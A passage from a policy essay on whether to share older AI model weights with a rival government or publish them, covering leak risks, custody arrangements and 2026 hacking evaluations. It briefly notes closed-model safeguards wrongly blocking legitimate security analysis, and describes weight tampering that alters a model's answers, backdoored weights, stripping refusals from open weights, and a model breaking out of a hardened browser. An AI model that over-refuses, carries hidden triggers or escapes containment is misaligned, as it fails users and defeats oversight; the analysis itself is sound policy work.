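This arrangement is easier to keep than an offer to a rival, because the sharer wants the gap and still controls what it shares. TSMC owns and runs its foreign plants, and many of them are in friendly countries. The rule also allows TSMC to build plants with older technology abroad but doesn't require it to, so those countries are guaranteed nothing. The gap has already grown from one generation to two, which shows how easily a sharer can widen it when the recipient has no agreement on its size.

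### How model weights differ from chips

A chip can do only so much work and eventually wears out, so a country needs many and has to keep buying more. The seller can therefore limit the quantity as well as the quality, as Washington did with its cap of half of American sales, and can stop deliveries at any time, as Nvidia did. A model has to be delivered only once, because the recipient can copy the weights to every data center it has. After that, the sharer can withhold only the next model.

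The small output of China's best chip plants also limited what it gained from them. In 2008, only about 7 percent of the chips China made were within one generation of the state of the art, and most were four to seven generations old. By contrast, if China obtained a single copy of a new AI model, every Chinese lab with enough computing power could run it.

One of Beijing's objections to the H200 would not apply to a shared model, because China could copy the weights and keep using them without American goodwill. The fear of hidden vulnerabilities would remain, since the weights could contain a backdoor.

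Model weights are more like chipmaking equipment than like chips. A buyer of the equipment can keep making things with it, learn from using it and sometimes adapt it beyond its original purpose. The United States failed to keep a fixed lead in chipmaking equipment. Other suppliers undercut that effort, and a delay on American models would face the same problem whenever another developer published a newer model.

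Generations are easier to define for chips than for models. Feature size was a physical length, so GAO could use it to compare two countries over fifteen years. Even for chips, though, generation is only a rough guide to performance. Nvidia's H20 and H200 belong to the same family, but the H200 is almost six times as powerful. When the H200 became legal to export, older and weaker Nvidia chips such as the H100 were still banned. In 2002, the Defense Department disputed GAO's finding that China was only one generation behind, even though generations could be measured by a physical length.

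## Should older models go to one government or to everyone?

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a sharer can give them to everyone for about what it costs to give them to one government. The choice affects what the sharer can ask for in return, how far the recipient can trust the offer, and who else gets the model.

| | Transfer to one government | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The recipient and the companies it favors | Anyone with enough chips, including allies, small companies and criminals |
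| Can the sharer undo it? | No, but it can withhold the next model | No, and it can withhold the next model only from everyone at once |
| What can it ask for? | Restraint, inspections or payment | Almost nothing from any one country |
| Can it monitor use? | Only if the recipient admits inspectors | No |
| Could the weights spread? | Yes, through theft, a leak or resale | They already have |
| What does it signal? | A deal with one government | A general policy that favors nobody |

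### Credibility or bargaining power

Publishing older models makes the promise of each delivery more credible. Anyone can check whether the files are available on the release date, and a sharer that misses the date disappoints its own customers and allies as well as the rival. Publishing also can't exclude one country, because a Chinese lab could download the files through another country within hours.

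The sharer can't ask China for anything in return if it releases older models to everyone. With a transfer to one government, it can still threaten to stop deliveries. Stafford and Trager's deal depends on that threat, and the sharer could also use it to ask for inspections or an end to spying.

The threat is strong only if the recipient can't get an equally good model elsewhere. The best free models are about three to eight months behind the frontier, so few governments would give up much for a private copy of a year-old model. A private copy gives the sharer bargaining power if the sharing delay is shorter than the free models' lag, or if the model has an ability the free ones lack.

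A transfer can also turn into a public release without the sharer's consent. If the recipient installs the weights at five sites, each with a 3 percent chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 14 percent. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. A Chinese government that received American weights might also pass them to Chinese labs, many of which publish their models. That government would have some reason to be careful, though, because a leak would end its advantage over other countries and might end the deliveries.

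Giving an older model to one government shows goodwill more clearly than releasing it publicly, which the sharer might have done anyway to win customers. But it is harder to defend at home. An American president could present open releases as a way to compete with Chinese models, but critics would call giving a model privately to Beijing a gift to a rival. Allies who received nothing would probably complain too.

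### Can a recipient trust a private copy?

The recipient of a private copy has to worry that the sharer changed the model before handing it over. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that a hidden change can greatly alter a model's answers. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes how the company's researchers remotely altered a model's weights while it was running on an Nvidia platform. The change greatly raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

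Eclypsium's attack took less than a minute, but the attacker already needed access to the network, and some protections had to be off. Nvidia replied that it already knew of such attacks and that strong memory protections block them. Whoever shares a model would not need access to the recipient's network, because they could alter the file before delivering it, and the recipient's own security would not help.

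A public release reduces this risk because everyone gets the same file. China could download it through several countries and compare the hashes to check that it had not received a special version. If the public file contained a backdoor, it would also be on the machines of American companies and allies, and thousands of outside researchers could look for it. They might still miss one that only a rare phrase triggers.

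The recipient of private copies also has to worry that the deliveries will stop, even if it is a close ally. Aliyeva's *US shared secret AI tech with Britain* cites media reports that in late September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving their latest models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) while it reviewed the arrangement. The administration later reversed the decision, reportedly in part because a British minister pressed it to. A rival state could expect less lenient treatment, since Britain had access for safety testing and was not competing with the American labs.

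### How governments have held weights so far

American companies have placed frontier models with their own government for several years. In May 2024 Microsoft installed a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud that serves American intelligence agencies and has no connection to the internet. According to Fortune (2024), a Microsoft executive said no major language model had run in complete isolation before. The agencies wanted the isolation to protect the secrets they typed into the model, but it also protects the weights from outside hackers.

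In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would review selected uses of the model and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. In May, an OpenAI representative with armed guards brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox article quoted by van der Weij. OpenAI had launched o3 only a month earlier, so the laboratory got a current model.

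Venado now runs on a classified network, and scientists from three weapons laboratories share it. Their research subjects include the aging of plutonium and protection against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Moving the machine to the secure network cut off several unclassified research projects.

The guards and the isolated network keep outsiders away from the weights, but they don't stop the laboratory from copying or retraining the model. OpenAI can rely on a contract and American courts to prevent that, but it would have neither if the weights were in Beijing.

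Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard it is to attach conditions to a model on someone else's classified network. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, that the company asked in early 2026 to exclude two military uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

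In April Anthropic told an appeals court that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks, Newsday reports. According to Axios, the company also says that it can't see how the Pentagon uses the model or shut it down, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. This was meant to reassure the Pentagon, but it also means Anthropic couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was respecting its conditions. Anyone who shared weights with a rival and wanted to monitor their use would need inspectors inside the rival's data centers.

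By May 2026, the Pentagon had also agreed to use xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. A recipient with other suppliers can refuse a sharer's conditions, even when the sharer has one of the best models.

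### Old models can still do harm

A model that was the best in the world last year can still do everything it could do then, even if it ranks tenth today. If frontier models keep improving, a policy of releasing them after a fixed delay will eventually release one that can help its users do serious harm, and a longer delay would only postpone that.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between controlling frontier AI and controlling a fixed ability. A government concerned with the frontier, perhaps to keep its lead, can focus on the few organizations that can afford the largest training runs. Keeping a fixed ability from terrorists, such as help with hacking a power grid, is harder because that ability gets cheaper every year. Toner writes that a powerful home computer can often run what needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years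 earlier.

Dangerous abilities will therefore spread to some extent even if the leader shares nothing. As with a rival, the leader's release gives attackers an ability sooner only if open-weight developers would take longer than the delay to match it. With a 12-month delay, the release makes no difference if those developers need 7 months, but attackers get the ability a year sooner if they need 24.

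A public release schedule that gives a rival a hacking ability six months sooner also gives it to criminals six months sooner. Only a transfer to the rival's government can help the rival without also helping criminals, and only as long as the weights don't leak.

Published weights are also harder to control than a model that users can reach only through its developer's service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can remove a published model's safety limits and run it where nobody sees what they do. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, calls open models' safeguards "effectively meaningless". By contrast, when Anthropic recently found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban them because Claude runs on systems Anthropic oversees.

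### Using the delay to prepare

Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can get ready. For hacking, they could train the staff of power and water companies, build the newest models into common security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. For biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines.

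*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a closely related idea. It argues that restricting who gets AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that restriction blocks good uses along with bad ones. It recommends that society reduce the harm a given ability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Toner adds that this work has to be finished before the ability becomes widely available.

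Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the opposing view, that some models should never spread. They want governments to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and require technical safeguards. In her reply, Toner accepts their description of the danger but thinks that enforcing such a ban indefinitely would require ever more surveillance and still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. There is no such bottleneck for AI weights once somebody has published them.

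A public release schedule would help defenders in one way, because it tells them the latest date by which they must be ready. It can't promise them that much time, however. If L is the delay before release, ℓ is how long open-weight developers take to match a dangerous ability, and w is how long it takes to discover that ability, the buffer is

B = min(L, ℓ) − w

If the sharer releases models after twelve months, open developers are seven months behind, and an ability takes one month to discover, defenders have six months to prepare before open developers match it. The sharer can't lengthen this period by waiting longer, because other developers will publish first. It can help only by testing its models early and warning people, which is one of the two methods Toner recommends. The other is a limited delay before release, which works for abilities that open developers can't yet match.

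Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic about society's chances. Her argument also leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control, which time to prepare may not reduce.

### Would twelve months have been enough in 2026?

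Hacking is the best test of the buffer so far because testers measured large advances by several models in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could do before April 2025.

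AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended target.

The results also suggest that a test on release day underestimates what a model will be able to do later. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. Anyone with published weights could use more tokens. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it also completed AISI's second simulation, of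 an industrial system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed that simulation. A sharing agreement would need to specify which version the recipient gets.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra cover some of what AISI left open, since they used well-protected software. On August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety rules. It confirmed this on September 1. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

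- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. On a separate test of turning known flaws into attacks, Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found two further, previously unknown flaws. These are the company's own findings about software, and they don't show how Astra would do against a large network with a security team.

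With a twelve-month delay, the public would get Mythos Preview in April 2027 and Astra in September 2027. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, another developer will have published a model as good as Astra by about April 2027, and OpenAI's release would change little. But open models may take longer to match this particular ability, as Kimi K3's failure in the July hacking test suggests. If open developers needed two years to match Astra, OpenAI's release would give attackers the ability a year early.

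A year is probably enough for browsers and phones, whose makers can use the newest models to find flaws, then send out fixes within weeks. It is much less likely to be enough for factories, hospitals and water companies, which often run old equipment that they can't easily update. AISI advised organizations to install updates, control access and keep logs. Security staff have heard this advice for years, but many organizations still don't follow it.

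Faster progress also helps defenders who use the newest models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat the faster trend. With an eight-month doubling time, defenders with the newest model could automate tasks 2.8 times as long as attackers with a year-old one. At 4.7 months, the ratio is 5.9, but only organizations that use the newest model get this advantage.

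Astra's weights might not be safe to publish a year later, even though OpenAI judged the model safe enough to sell. Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests in tests designed to get around its limits, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relies on programs that screen conversations, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and monitors that stop the model when it exceeds its instructions. These additional safeguards run on OpenAI's servers and would not come with the weights. Users who had the weights could also remove the model's trained refusals.

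### The case for publishing

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

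That month, when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified its analysis of the attackers' code as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. This is a good argument for having some capable open models, though existing ones were good enough for the job.

Published weights also protect users from losing access to a model when its supplier withdraws it. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone. The controls ended on June 30. A foreign hospital or ministry that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, but it could have kept using an open model on its own machines.

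Independent researchers can also study how a published model works internally and repeat each other's experiments, which a company that sells access can prevent. If companies can build on last year's best model, the leading labs have to keep improving to justify their prices. A transfer to a government provides none of these benefits. It may also strengthen that government against its own citizens, since mass surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic tried to exclude.

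### Combining transfer and publication

A sharer could give each model to a government first and publish it later. Suppose China is seven months behind on its own, gets a private copy of each American model after four months, and can download the public version after twelve. If China broke its side of the deal, the United States could stop sending private copies. China would then be seven months behind again, and the public releases would still keep it from falling more than twelve months behind.

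Carrying out the threat would then set China back three months today, and at most eight if its own research fell far behind. That gives the United States some bargaining power, and China knows the most it can lose. Moving the public date later increases both that power and China's possible loss. The arrangement works only if the United States keeps publishing during a dispute, when it would be most tempted to stop.

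The United States already uses a domestic version of this sequence. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release, though participation is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Both stages gave customers only remote access, so OpenAI could have withdrawn the model later if something had gone wrong. Weights can't be withdrawn once they are public, so any objection has to be raised during the private stage.

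OpenAI divided access to Astra by the model's abilities. Ordinary customers get the general model, while its advanced hacking features go first to a small group of testers and then to other defenders. A company can do this on its own servers by deciding which requests to answer. To divide access the same way when releasing weights, it would have to train the hacking ability out of the public version, which might damage the model's ordinary programming skill because the two overlap.

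The sharer could also publish only the models that pass a risk evaluation, as in the Manhattan Institute proposal. A fixed risk limit would make the publication dates uncertain and could end the schedule altogether. If evaluators refused every model that met OpenAI's Critical threshold, publication would stop when Astra was due in September 2027. It might never resume, because later frontier models would probably be at least as capable.

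Evaluators could instead ask whether a release would give attackers anything they can't already download, and how well defenders have prepared. Publication could then resume as open models caught up or defenses improved. But a model that passes because free models are equally dangerous would also give the rival little new hacking ability.

If a model fails, the sharer could still give it to the rival's government alone. Both governments have reason to keep such models from terrorists, and Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two countries could cooperate against misuse by non-state groups. But many defenders fear attacks by states most. If everyone got the safer models and only the rival's government got the rest, the most dangerous models would go to the government best able to use them against the sharer.
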